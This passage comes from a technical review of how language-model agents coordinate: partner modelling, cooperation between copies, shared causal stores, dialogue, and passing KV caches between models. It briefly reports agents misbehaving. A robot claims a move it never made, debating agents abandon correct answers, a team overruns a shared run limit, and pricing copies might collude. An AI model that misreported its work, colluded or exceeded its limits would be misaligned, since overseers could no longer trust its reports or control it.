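They tried two standard algorithms for picking a prediction. Follow-the-Leader uses the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge gives each simulated partner a weight, multiplies that weight by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after every mistake, and picks a partner at random in proportion to the weights. If only the order-1 prediction is correct in the first round, the probability of picking the order-1 partner rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and after a second such round it rises to 0.79.

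Both versions worked well with partners of fixed order. Follow-the-Leader scored 75 in both matrix games with partners of order 0 or 2, and 70 with order-1 partners. The 5-point difference is consistent with an agent that starts by assuming order 0, loses the first round and then corrects itself. Hedge scored between 70 and 73.3 because its random picks occasionally made it lose a round.

When two adaptive agents played each other, the ranking reversed. Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 in both matrix games and needed 27.2 steps on the narrow grid. They start with the same guess, see the same evidence and revise their guess in the same way at the same time, so each keeps adapting to what the other has just stopped doing. Two Hedge agents scored 68.2 and 64.3 in the matrix games and needed 8.6 steps on the narrow grid, because their random picks soon made them differ. A team of identical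 adaptive agents therefore needs some randomness or a fixed assignment of roles.

In Overcooked, the adaptive agents also played with partners that weren't language models. Follow-the-Leader took an average of 48.0 steps across a range of partners and Hedge took 49.2, compared with 56.0 for the best fixed-order agent. But an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning took 49.1, so explicit reasoning about depth gave little or no advantage.

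The adaptive agents mostly classified both this trained agent and a simple planning program as order 0. But order-0 and order-2 agents sometimes choose the same action, and observation can't distinguish them in those cases, however long it continues.

Depth matters less when there are many good answers or when agents choose less predictably. Mu and colleagues showed this by adding a third option to the one-round-memory game and making the language model's choices more random. Mismatched pairs then scored between 40.5 and 66 points and adjacent pairs between 46.5 and 74, with an order-1 agent and an order-2 partner doing worse than some mismatched pairs. Two agents choosing at random would average 50, since they would differ two-thirds of the time. Because the researchers made both changes together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

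### When partner models do not help

In one case in the longer-memory game, partner models lowered scores. Two agents without them averaged 11.7 points, while two order-1 agents, which use them, scored zero.

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) found mixed effects in a more realistic task. Three language-model agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent had to write down what it expected the others to do. In others, the agents also recorded their own beliefs, which a logic program checked for contradictions.

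GPT-4o kept the districts healthy whether or not it had to make predictions about its partners and record its own beliefs. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it did both. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only made predictions about its partners, and got worse when it also had to record its own beliefs. Weaker models often made wrong predictions about their partners and coordinated badly as a result. The study had no significance tests, and all five models it covered are now old. Its agents also posted their plans in a shared memory, which left less for them to infer.

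A partner model can fail to help because information about the partner isn't useful or because the agent gets it wrong. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the information is useful and that getting it right is the harder part, at least when the partner is human. The study recorded 25 pairs of people, in which one person guided the other in drawing a route on a map. For each of 2,987 actions, participants reported their own reasoning, what they thought their partner intended and how well they understood the shared goal. These reports helped language models predict what people would do next, but the six models tested had limited ability to infer people's reasoning themselves.

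### Agents that know they reason alike

Copies of the same model can predict each other more easily because each can consider what it would do itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this can support cooperation even between selfish agents.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If both agents cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defection, because an agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does. But an agent that knows it faces a copy can infer that the copy will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each or 1 each, so it should cooperate.

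Certainty isn't necessary. Let p be the probability that the partner is a copy, and suppose that otherwise it cooperates with some probability q, independently of the agent's choice. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2p + (1 − p)2q

defect: p + (1 − p)(1 + 2q)

The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent should cooperate if p is more than a half, whatever q is.

Agents can also discover their similarity through play. In another example, two identical agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round and start with a belief α that the other is a copy. If α is 0.2, both defect at first. Every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies, because two unrelated agents would be less likely to keep matching. Let m be the prior probability that an agent's policy would have defected in every round so far. A pair of copies produces this history with probability m and an unrelated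 pair with probability m², which gives

p = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Once m falls below 0.25, p rises above 0.5 and both agents switch to cooperation for good. However, m can't fall below the prior probability of a policy that goes on defecting forever. If that prior is 0.1, agents that start with α at or below 1/11, about 9 per cent, never cooperate, even though they are identical. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be fairly high, because a world with two copies of one agent is simpler to describe than a world with two different agents.

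The theory rests on strong assumptions. Each agent must assign a nonzero initial probability to the world it is in, including a correct description of itself. It must also have beliefs about what would happen if it took each possible action, even those it never takes. In its most general form, the theory describes idealised agents that consider every computable world, which no real system can do.

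The most disputed assumption, which comes from evidential decision theory, is that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Supporters of causal decision theory object that an agent should consider only what its choice brings about. Defecting doesn't make the copy defect, and whatever the copy chooses, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. Supporters of the evidential view reply that an exact copy in the same situation can't choose differently, so the payoff of 3 is never available. This reply is persuasive for perfect copies but much less so for agents that are merely similar. Their past choices may have matched because of shared habits that are weak evidence about the current decision.

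Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current AI models also predict what tends to follow an action, without separating cause from correlation. This similarity may describe how such models would reason, but it doesn't show that their reasoning would be right. The approach also carries a practical risk, because if both agents always cooperate, neither tests its belief that the other would defect if it defected itself. An agent could therefore hold this belief about a partner that would carry on cooperating, or about one that is waiting for a good moment to defect.

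Similarity also helps only when the agents need to do the same thing. Two copies can both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the game that rewards different choices, their similarity keeps their payoff at 0. Copies of a language model may decide differently even when they read the same files, because their outputs are partly random. A designer who relies on similarity to make them cooperate would have to establish how alike their decisions are. Reasoning from similarity could also lead copies of one pricing agent, working for rival shops, to keep prices high without communicating.

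## Building an explicit model that all agents read and revise

Agents that infer a partner's beliefs from its actions can guess wrong. A designer who controls the whole team can instead keep one model of the world outside the agents, in a store that all of them read and edit. Each agent's network may still represent the world differently, but the team has one written version to check, correct and act on.

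### From blackboards to causal models

*AutoScientists* (2026), a paper on teams of agents that run long series of experiments, traces this kind of coordination to blackboard systems such as Hearsay-II, a 1970s speech-recognition program. Hearsay-II's modules for sounds, words and grammar posted guesses about a sentence in a shared workspace and built on each other's guesses without communicating directly.

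*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) does the same with language models. Its agents have no memory of their own and communicate only through the blackboard. One agent points out errors, another looks for contradictions, and a control unit picks which agent acts next.

Unlike a blackboard, which can hold any text, a shared causal model has typed entries. The model for the two robots that disagree about the warning lamp might look like this.

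| Entry | Kind | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine has a warning lamp | Entity | Robot 1's camera | Committed |
| Heat makes the lamp glow | Causal link | Robot 1, from the wiring diagram | Contested |
| The lamp causes the heat | Causal link | Robot 2, from a month of readings | Contested |
| Saving the machine comes before finishing the shift | Goal | Factory manager | Committed |
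| One controlled test settles a causal link | Rule of evidence | Factory manager | Committed |

The statuses come from Jain's (2026) position paper on human-AI decisions, *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, which marks each premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected. If robot 1's camera turns out to be faulty, the team can use the recorded sources to find every entry that relied on it.

### One cycle of revision

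Suppose robot 2 wants to cut the lamp's wire to keep the machine cool.

1. Observe: the machine runs hot, the lamp glows, and both robots log it.
2. Propose an edit: robot 2 adds the link from lamp to heat, and a plan to cut the wire that depends on it.
3. Detect a conflict: the store already has a link from heat to lamp. The two links would form a loop, which this kind of causal graph doesn't allow, so the software marks both as contested.
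4. Test: while the machine is hot, a technician disconnects the lamp. Robot 2's link predicts that the machine will cool down, and robot 1's predicts that it won't.
5. Revise: the machine stays hot, so the software rejects robot 2's link and records the test as the reason.
6. Act: the plan to cut the wire has lost its basis, so the robots stop the machine and fetch the engineer.

In the last step, Jain allows an action only if every premise it depends on is committed, unless the human expert overrides this rule and logs the risk. Testing every premise would be too slow, so Jain would test only those that could change the decision, and only when the answer is worth the effort. Suppose stopping the machine means a loss of 70, running it means a loss of 100 if robot 1 is right, and cutting the wire and running it means no loss if robot 2 is right. If the robots consider both links equally likely,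 the average loss from running the machine is 50. With a test, they would stop the machine only if robot 1 is right, which lowers the average loss to 35, so the test is worth up to 15. If they gave robot 1's link a probability of only 0.2, the test would be worth up to 6.

Several systems let a language model propose edits but leave the decision to other software. *CauScientist* (2026) has a model propose adding, deleting or reversing causal links, scores each edit against data, and lists the failed edits so that the model doesn't propose them again. In *AgentCBO* (2026), a language model proposes causal graphs, a "commit gate" controls whether a new graph replaces the old one, and a separate optimiser chooses the interventions. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) keeps language models out of the search for causal links, because their suggestions aren't evidence. Excluding them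 seems too strict for a store that marks suggestions as drafts, but the lack of evidence is a good reason not to promote a link just because two agents find it plausible.

The store can also fail in more mundane ways. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that, in its own production service, the step that removes duplicates could pre-empt the step that detects contradictions. A filter like this might discard "the lamp is disconnected" as a near-copy of "the lamp is connected". Jlassi (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ranks conflicting claims by how recent they are, how well the software could verify their evidence and how reliable their source has been. An agent's stated confidence doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking could still favour a false claim if it is recent and comes from a reliable source.

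Letting all agents read the same entry may not be enough either. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a team of three agents a joint limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four out of five when the agents could see the running total. It never exceeded the limit when the software blocked the 21st run.

### Merging models that differ in detail

Opposite links are easy to spot, but agents may also describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) defines when a policymaker can merge causal models from several human experts. The definitions apply to formal models, so they should work equally well for models written by AI agents.

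Suppose robot 1's model says that worn bearings cause heat, and robot 2's says that worn bearings cause friction, which causes heat. Robot 2's model contains at least as much information about heat if:

- worn bearings are still the direct cause of heat when one leaves friction out
- no outside influence reaches heat except through worn bearings
- both models predict the same heat whenever someone sets the variables they share.

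The models are compatible if, for each shared variable, one of them meets these conditions. The merged model takes its account of each variable from whichever model is more informative about it, and every conclusion that held in either original still holds.

Many real models are incompatible. In one example, two experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields, but one believes that political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields, while the other believes that it causes famine directly and doesn't affect yields. Neither account contains the other, so a policymaker can't merge them. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest merging the compatible parts and giving each remaining version a probability based on the experts' reliability. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends the method to experts who disagree about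 structure because they focus on different aspects of a problem.

Merging models is meant for cases where the original data no longer exist. Alrajeh and colleagues say that anyone who still has the data should learn a single model from them instead, and AI agents usually still have their logs. But pooling those logs wouldn't settle the dispute about the lamp, since both robots' models fit every ordinary reading.

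### Collaborative causal sensemaking

Jain and Khurana propose something similar for a human expert and an AI assistant, called collaborative causal sensemaking. Each partner has a world model W and a goal structure G, and both change as evidence comes in. The objective rewards success at the task and penalises divergence between the partners' world models and between their goals.

In the running example, a physics teacher, Dr. Di, and her assistant, Lev, help a student called Ty. If Lev blames Ty's mistakes on poor diagrams while Dr. Di suspects that he misunderstands the vocabulary, their world models differ. If Lev tries to raise test scores while she wants deeper understanding, their goals differ. Under local alignment, they need to agree only about Ty and the current lesson.

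The proposal has three main components:

- An editable causal graph. The language model turns conversation and observations into edits, while a simpler program checks them for consistency, predicts what would happen under other conditions and records where each edit came from.
- A reward machine, which writes a goal as a set of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. For a repair robot, the stages might be "no part", "has part" and "repaired", with a reward only for moving from the second to the third. Anyone can read the required order and change it.
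- A memory of why the model changed. After Dr. Di learns that Ty's diagrams are right but his explanations are wrong, she gives diagram practice a lower priority. Lev stores all three facts and can suggest looking at vocabulary when another student shows the same pattern.

The objective is only a sketch, because nobody can observe a person's world model or goals directly. Lev would have to infer them from what Dr. Di does, says and writes, using substitutes such as the distance between two causal graphs. This agenda for human-AI teams is still untested. Jain's later paper predicts that such a store would reduce the time needed to reach equally good decisions, but it reports no experiment either.

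Some of this is easier when both partners are AI systems. Each can write down its model in the same format, and they can check thousands of entries without tiring. They can also work separately before comparing results. In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), agents investigate different research questions in parallel, and then each agent sees all the results before they propose the next step.

Other parts become harder. In Jain's design, the expert sets the goals, decides what counts as evidence and makes the final commitments. A team of AI agents has no such person unless the designer provides one, and copies of one model may all accept the same bad evidence. The written graph may also reflect little of how the agents make decisions.

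In Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, AI agents share a structured world model (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). Agents that analyse data and agents that read papers add summaries to the model, and the system uses it to choose up to ten tasks for the next cycle. An average run involves about 200 agent tasks and 1,500 papers, and every statement in the final reports cites either code or a paper.

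Experts checked 102 of these statements. They confirmed 85.5 per cent of those based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent of those that interpreted the two together. Recording sources makes errors easier to trace, but it doesn't prevent agents from drawing bad conclusions from good entries. The figures are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much the shared model contributed.

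### Aligning world models through dialogue

Agents might not need a shared store if they could keep their models aligned by exchanging messages. In theory this should help a lot, because agents that share all their observations can plan as if they were one agent. They then avoid the doubly exponential worst-case planning time for agents with only local views.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tested this with two simulated household robots, each controlled by a language model. The robots started in different rooms and had tasks such as moving objects to a shelf in a certain order. Only one of them could clean things, fill them or switch them on. In some conditions, sending a message used up a step in which the robot could have acted, and in others it did not.

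The measures use two sets for each robot. The observation set V contains everything the robot has seen, and the belief set B adds everything its partner has mentioned. Overlap is the number of items in both robots' sets divided by the number in either. Suppose each robot has seen eight objects, six in common, which gives an overlap of 6/10 = 0.6. If robot 1 mentions an object that only it has seen, the overlap in beliefs rises to 7/10 = 0.7. If it instead mentions a lamp that neither has seen, the lamp is added only to robot 2's belief set, and the overlap falls to 6/11 ≈ 0.55.

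The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Same action" is how often the robots chose an identical action when planning at the same time.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Same action | Messages per task | Overlap in observations | Overlap in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Messages cost a step | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Messages cost a step, robots encouraged to talk | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
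| Free messages | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Free messages, robots encouraged to talk | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

When the robots talked, they almost stopped duplicating each other's actions, but they completed fewer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku also did 37 percentage points worse with costly messages than with none, and Mistral Large did 5 points worse. The silent robots ended up with the most similar world models because both explored nearly everything.

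The robots often mentioned things that neither had seen. These made up 66 per cent of mentions when messages were costly. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür excluded these mentions, dialogue brought the robots' beliefs closer together in every condition. In one task, a robot told its partner where it had put a toy pineapple and what to place next to it. The pair finished the whole task, but completed only a third of it without dialogue.

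In one task, a robot said it had moved a kettle when it hadn't. Its partner couldn't find the kettle but confirmed the move anyway. When the first robot then reported that it didn't know where the kettle was, the partner insisted that this part of the task was complete. The robots completed none of the task, compared with 83 per cent when they didn't communicate.

The study has some weaknesses. Its count doesn't separate objects that a robot merely expects to find from those it invents. It also never adds a robot's own claims to that robot's belief set, so two robots that believe in the same imaginary object count as disagreeing. The success rates supposedly come from 80 tasks, but 70.6 per cent isn't a whole number of successes out of 80. The models date from 2024, and current ones may invent fewer objects.

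A store with sources should still catch failures like the kettle one, because "The kettle is in the entryway" would have remained a draft until one of the robots had seen it there.

### What messages cannot settle

The robots could have avoided the kettle mistake, because their own observations contradicted the claim. Heng proves that even agents that communicate perfectly cannot distinguish two situations that look the same to every agent, because each message depends only on what the agents have observed and on earlier messages.

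For example, robot 1 can see the lamp and robot 2 can see a temperature gauge. Stopping the machine unnecessarily would ruin a batch.

| Situation | Robot 1 sees | Robot 2 sees | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is overheating | Lamp lit | High reading | Stop |
| The lamp is faulty | Lamp lit | Normal reading | Keep running |
| The gauge is faulty and has set off the lamp | Lamp lit | High reading | Keep running |

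Robot 1 alone can't distinguish any of these situations. It can learn whether the lamp is faulty from one message from robot 2. But overheating and a faulty gauge produce the same pair of observations, so the robots can't tell which it is, however long they talk.

By Heng's theorem, agents can guarantee a valid action if and only if all the situations that fit their observations share a valid action. If k situations look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, even a team that randomizes its choices can't guarantee a success rate above 1/k. Here the limit is 1/2, because the probabilities of stopping and continuing add up to 1.

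This is a worst-case limit. If the gauge is at fault in only one case in ten, stopping the machine whenever the reading is high is right 90 per cent of the time. The problem disappears if some cautious action, such as running the machine at half speed, is acceptable in both situations. Otherwise the robots need a new observation, for example from a second thermometer. They also need an intervention to settle their dispute about the lamp, because discussing the old logs can't supply the missing information. Agents that exchange internal states instead of text face the same limit.

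Teams of language models are often built as if more discussion could make up for missing facts, although the proof that it can't is simple. Heng tested this with 40 logs in which three teams kept changing a shared setting, and GPT-6 Sol had to name the current version. It got all 40 right when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three versions were possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right depending on how long it reasoned. Adding a second agent to check the answer gave 13 out of 40, and a vote over five attempts gave 13 out of 39. With one added sentence stating the current version, the model again got all 40 right.

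Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than guessing on a similar set of 80 tasks. In 76 of them, it named the version from before the hidden event. Several copies making this same error would have agreed on the wrong answer.

### When agreement is rewarded

Penalising differences between models, as Jain and Khurana's objective does, can reward an agent more for giving in to its partner's false model than for correcting it. Suppose two agents score 10 per round when both use the true model and 6 when either uses a false one, with a penalty of 5 in any round when their models differ. An agent that knows its partner is wrong can adopt the false model and score 6 per round. Or it can keep its own model and run a test that convinces the partner, scoring 6 − 5 = 1 in that round and 10 in each later one. Giving in scores higher over two rounds (12 against 11) but lower over three (18 against 21). With a penalty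 of 20, it takes seven rounds for running the test to score higher.

Training on agreement has had similar effects within single models. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers drives it towards the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when a model is trained for a long time on rewards derived from its own outputs, with no check against the right answers, it can learn to exploit the reward and its performance can collapse.

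Agents can also give in to each other without any such training. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had language models debate multiple-choice questions for five rounds. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B initially disagreed about a common-sense question and one of them was right, they failed to agree on the right answer 86 per cent of the time. With three copies, this fell to 49 per cent. Agents that abandoned right answers more often also scored higher for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because another language model scored sycophancy partly by checking whether agents had changed their answers to match others.

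Jain and Khurana want the assistant to keep its own hypothesis and challenge the expert's. They would also reward disagreements that lead to tests neither partner would have run alone. They acknowledge that an agent trained not to give in could become overconfident or manipulative.

Telling agents to value accuracy may not stop them from abandoning correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) instructed debating agents to maximise a score based on correct answers, but they switched from right to wrong answers about as often as they did without that instruction. Yao and colleagues instead instructed agents to be anything from very agreeable to very independent. Pairs of highly agreeable agents generally did worst, while the best teams often combined agreeable and independent agents. But the gains were small. For two copies of Qwen3-32B on the common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from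 82.0 to 83.9 per cent across all combinations.

A shared store can preserve disagreement whatever the agents' temperament. When two agents propose conflicting links, the store can keep both as contested entries, each labelled with the agent that proposed it, until a test decides between them. The designer can then reward each agent for predicting the test result, so that agents no longer gain by adopting a partner's false model.

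## Passing internal states between language models

A shared store contains only what agents have put into words. A language model computes much more than it writes, and whoever hosts two models can pass some of one model's internal states, which are arrays of numbers, directly to the other. Researchers call this latent communication. The model that sends its states is the sharer, and the one that uses them is the receiver. Latent communication can give the receiver information that a written model leaves out. However, the receiver can improve without using anything specific to the message it gets, so improvement alone does not show that the two models reason more alike.

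### What a text message leaves out

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates these numbers using information from earlier tokens, and the updated list is called the token's hidden state, or activation. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value from every token's hidden state. When it processes a new token, it forms a query, compares it with the keys of earlier tokens and averages those tokens' values, giving most weight to those whose keys best match the query. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

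Each kind of internal state can carry a message:

- Embeddings: suppose a model gives "bearing" a probability of 0.55 as its next word and "seal" 0.45. In text, it has to pick one. It could instead send an average of the two embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, which preserves both options. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, describe a 2024 method called CIPHER that works this way.
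- Hidden states: these include what the model has worked out about a token from its context, such as which machine "it" refers to.
- The KV cache: this covers every token at every layer, in the form that a model's attention already uses.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of information that can be lost when models communicate in text. A coding model sends a writing model instructions for where to insert a passage, but the writing model doesn't interpret a certain marker as a paragraph separator, so it puts the passage in the wrong place. The coding model's internal states would have shown how it interpreted the marker.

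They also tested whether a cache can hold useful information that its text doesn't. Putting worked examples before a question raised a model's accuracy from 58.4 to 63.4 per cent. When they deleted the examples' part of the cache, leaving only the question's part, accuracy was still 62.3 per cent. The question's wording was unchanged, but its keys and values contained some information from the examples.

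### Joining two caches

The simplest method joins the caches of two copies of one model. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) builds teams this way. Suppose agent A has read a fault report and written an analysis, 200 tokens in all, and agent B has a 50-token prompt for checking analyses.

1. When A finishes, its cache holds a key and a value for each of its 200 tokens at every layer.
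2. B processes its own prompt, which produces a cache of 50 tokens.
3. At every layer, the software appends A's keys and values to B's. The joint cache has 250 tokens.
4. The software corrects the positions. These models mark a token's position by rotating its key through angles proportional to the position. A's first token has the rotation for position 1, which B's first token also has. The software therefore rotates A's keys by another 50 positions, so that A's tokens occupy positions 51 to 250.
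5. B writes its answer from the joint cache, much as if it had read A's tokens itself.

This works directly only if both agents have the same parameters, because B's queries have to match A's keys. Suppose A's model represents heat along the first of two axes and B's model along the second. A's key for "overheating" might be (1, 0), and B's query for information about heat (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so B would give the relevant token too little attention. If the models differ in their number of layers or the length of their keys, the software can't build the joint cache. The position encoding also has to match, or the rotation in step 4 would put A's tokens in positions that B can't interpret.

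Even when A and B are copies of the same model, the result only approximates what B would have computed by reading the text. A computed its states with its own prompt in context, not B's, so they may reflect A's instructions.

Jin and colleagues found that messages passed as a model's cache withstand noise better than text. They gave one copy of Qwen3-8B another copy's partial solutions to 100 maths problems, mixed with sentences from unrelated problems. With ten unrelated sentences, the second copy solved 47 per cent of the problems from text and 93 per cent from the cache. Full teams that communicated through the cache used about a quarter to a third as many tokens as teams that communicated in text.

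### Adding to states or replacing them

In Jin and colleagues' method, B keeps its own cache and gains A's. Software could instead overwrite some of the receiver's states. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared adding states with overwriting them, for both caches and activations, using two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy read a passage that contained the answer to a question, and the other read the same passage with the answer blanked out.

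In the cache tests, the second copy answered 18 per cent of questions correctly by itself and 66.5 per cent when it had the full passage. Adding the first copy's cache raised its score to 55.5 per cent without any training. With a small trained adapter, it scored 69.5 per cent, which was not significantly different from its score with the full passage.

When Deng and colleagues replaced each of the receiver's correct keys with the most similar key it had produced on other texts, accuracy fell to zero, although the substitutes closely resembled the originals (the cosine similarity was 0.826). They attribute this to competition between keys. A token's weight is proportional to e raised to the score of its key. If the right key scores 5 and a rival scores 3, the right token gets 88 per cent of the weight the two share. If the right key's substitute scores only 2.5, that share falls to 38 per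 cent, so a modest change in a key can redirect the model's attention to the wrong token.

Activations don't compete in this way, and overwriting them worked better than adding to them. On questions that the receiver could answer from the full passage, overwriting gave the right answer 74.2 per cent of the time and adding 43.8 per cent. Deng and colleagues say that overwriting reached the receiver's ceiling, also 74.2 per cent, but that ceiling is calculated over all questions. Over all questions, overwriting scored 56.7 per cent, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the receiver's unaided 20 per cent and its ceiling.

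The researchers also told the software which words to overwrite and chose the layer after trying several. A team of models in practical use wouldn't have this help. When the model that read the full passage came from another family, GPT-Neo, neither caches nor activations transferred anything useful.

### Connecting different models

Other researchers have connected different models by training an adapter for each pair while keeping both models frozen, meaning that their weights don't change. In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same question. At each layer n of the receiver, a small network called a fuser computes a correction from both caches:

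C′ₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ)

Here Cₙ is the receiver's cache at layer n, Sₘ is the sharer's cache at the matching layer, and Fₙ is the fuser. Fu and colleagues match layers by counting back from the last one, and match tokens by the text they cover. A learned gate turns the correction off at layers where it doesn't help. As in Deng and colleagues' tests, adding worked much better than replacing. Average accuracy was 44.9 per cent when the fuser's output was added to the receiver's cache, and 20.7 per cent when it replaced the cache.

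Connecting two models of about half a billion parameters each takes fusers with 478 million parameters in total. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reduces this to 19.4 million by compressing keys and values together through a layer of 128 numbers. Its adapter was also more accurate than Cache-to-Cache. A second version condenses the sharer's cache into a summary, so the two models can read different passages.

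By contrast, *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates nearly the whole cache. Its adapter removes the sharer's position rotations, converts each group of keys and values with a separate small network, and then applies the receiver's rotations. The adapter first learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then learns to help the receiver answer. In half of the examples in this second stage, the receiver isn't given the question. The layer sizes imply that the adapter has about 300 million parameters for a receiver with 4 billion.

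*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes XKV, an adapter that summarises the sharer's and receiver's caches together. Each position in the receiver's cache retrieves its own update from this summary, so the receiver's cache influences what it gets from the sharer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues connected every pairing of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, and split the evidence for each question between sharer and receiver.

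| Interface | Trained parameters | Comparison with text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | 478 million | 3.1 to 5.4 points more accurate, depending on the sharer, and 2.5 times as fast on average |
| Latent Cache Flow, different passages | 26 million | 25.3% of answers exactly right against 20.5%, with the first token after 48 ms instead of 410 ms |
| Dense latent communication (Chen and colleagues' method) | About 300 million | With Qwen models that both saw the question, better on the three tests closest to its training data, worse on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test |
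| XKV | 4.55 million | Average score of 52.4 against 48.9, and 6.8 times as fast |

These gains probably overstate the advantage of internal states, because the adapters had training that the text systems lacked. Latent Cache Flow trained on the same kind of question it was tested on. Its receiver answered 25.3 per cent of questions exactly right with half of the paragraphs and a message about the rest, but only 16.8 per cent when it read all of them without an adapter. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of transferring information from the effect of adapting the receiver.

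Some of the text messages were also poor. Chen and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter receiver that couldn't see the question and had to rely on an 8-billion-parameter sharer. The receiver solved 91.4 per cent of a set of school maths problems using the sharer's states, passed through an adapter, compared with 28.0 per cent using text. But the same receiver solved 82.4 per cent alone when given the question, so it would have solved far more than 28 per cent if the sharer had just copied the question out. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study in which latent messages matched text but never beat it.

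### Testing whether the receiver uses the message

A trained adapter could help a receiver in two ways. It could pass on what the sharer has computed about the current question, or it could improve the receiver's answers regardless of what the sharer sends, for example by making the receiver more likely to use the right format. In the second case, the receiver would improve just as much if the sharer were working on a different question.

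Wu and colleagues separate these effects by swapping messages. They measure the receiver's accuracy with the message for the current question (A_M), with a message for a different question (A_D), and with no message (A_R). They then define

system gain = A_M − A_R

pairing gain = A_M − A_D

The system gain is how much better the receiver does with the full system than alone. The pairing gain is how much better it does with the right message than with a wrong one. The table gives both in percentage points for two existing methods and for Draft-KV, which Wu and colleagues designed to make the receiver's performance depend on the message's content.

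| Method and test | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache, OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| Cache-to-Cache, ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS, ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |
| Draft-KV, MMLU-Redux | 40.59 | 41.64 |

With Cache-to-Cache, the receiver did about equally well whichever question the sharer had read. Replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter sharer with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the sharer's accuracy by 29.85 points but the receiver's by only 3.54. LatentMAS also passes caches between agents, and only 0.60 points of its 4.86-point gain came from passing the right message. A tuned adapter can't explain the other 4.26 points, because LatentMAS trains nothing.

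Fu and colleagues had concluded that the sharer contributes. In their test, the score on MMLU-Redux was 42.92 per cent with a different model as the sharer, 42.17 per cent with the receiver's own model as the sharer, and 36.81 per cent when they fine-tuned the receiver alone. But those systems were trained separately, so they differ in more than the message. Swapping messages changes nothing else, so it is the more direct test. Wu and colleagues also trained several fusers themselves, in case the released one was unusual. In 13 of 20 tests the pairing gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in the other seven it was within a few points of zero.

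#### How Draft-KV works

In Cache-to-Cache, the sharer sends the states it formed while reading the question. A transformer's states for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the states for the question contain nothing from any answer that follows. In Draft-KV, the sharer first writes a draft answer and then sends the draft's keys and values.

The adapter converts these with simple linear maps and puts them in a separate memory. The receiver consults this memory alongside its own cache, through gates that start at zero. Both models are frozen, and the adapter has only 1.05 million parameters. It trains in three stages:

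1. The receiver learns to reproduce a text from the sharer's states for that text.
2. It learns to answer questions using the states from the sharer's draft, which may be wrong.
3. It learns to give the text of the right answer to multiple-choice science questions, with a safeguard against harm from mismatched messages.

For each example, the loss in the third stage is

N_M + 0.1 × max(0, N_D − N_R − 0.1)

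where N measures how unlikely the receiver finds the right answer with the matching message, a mismatched one or none. The second term penalises the adapter if a mismatched message does noticeably more harm than silence. Without such a safeguard, training could raise the pairing gain just by making the receiver worse when it gets the wrong message.

#### Results

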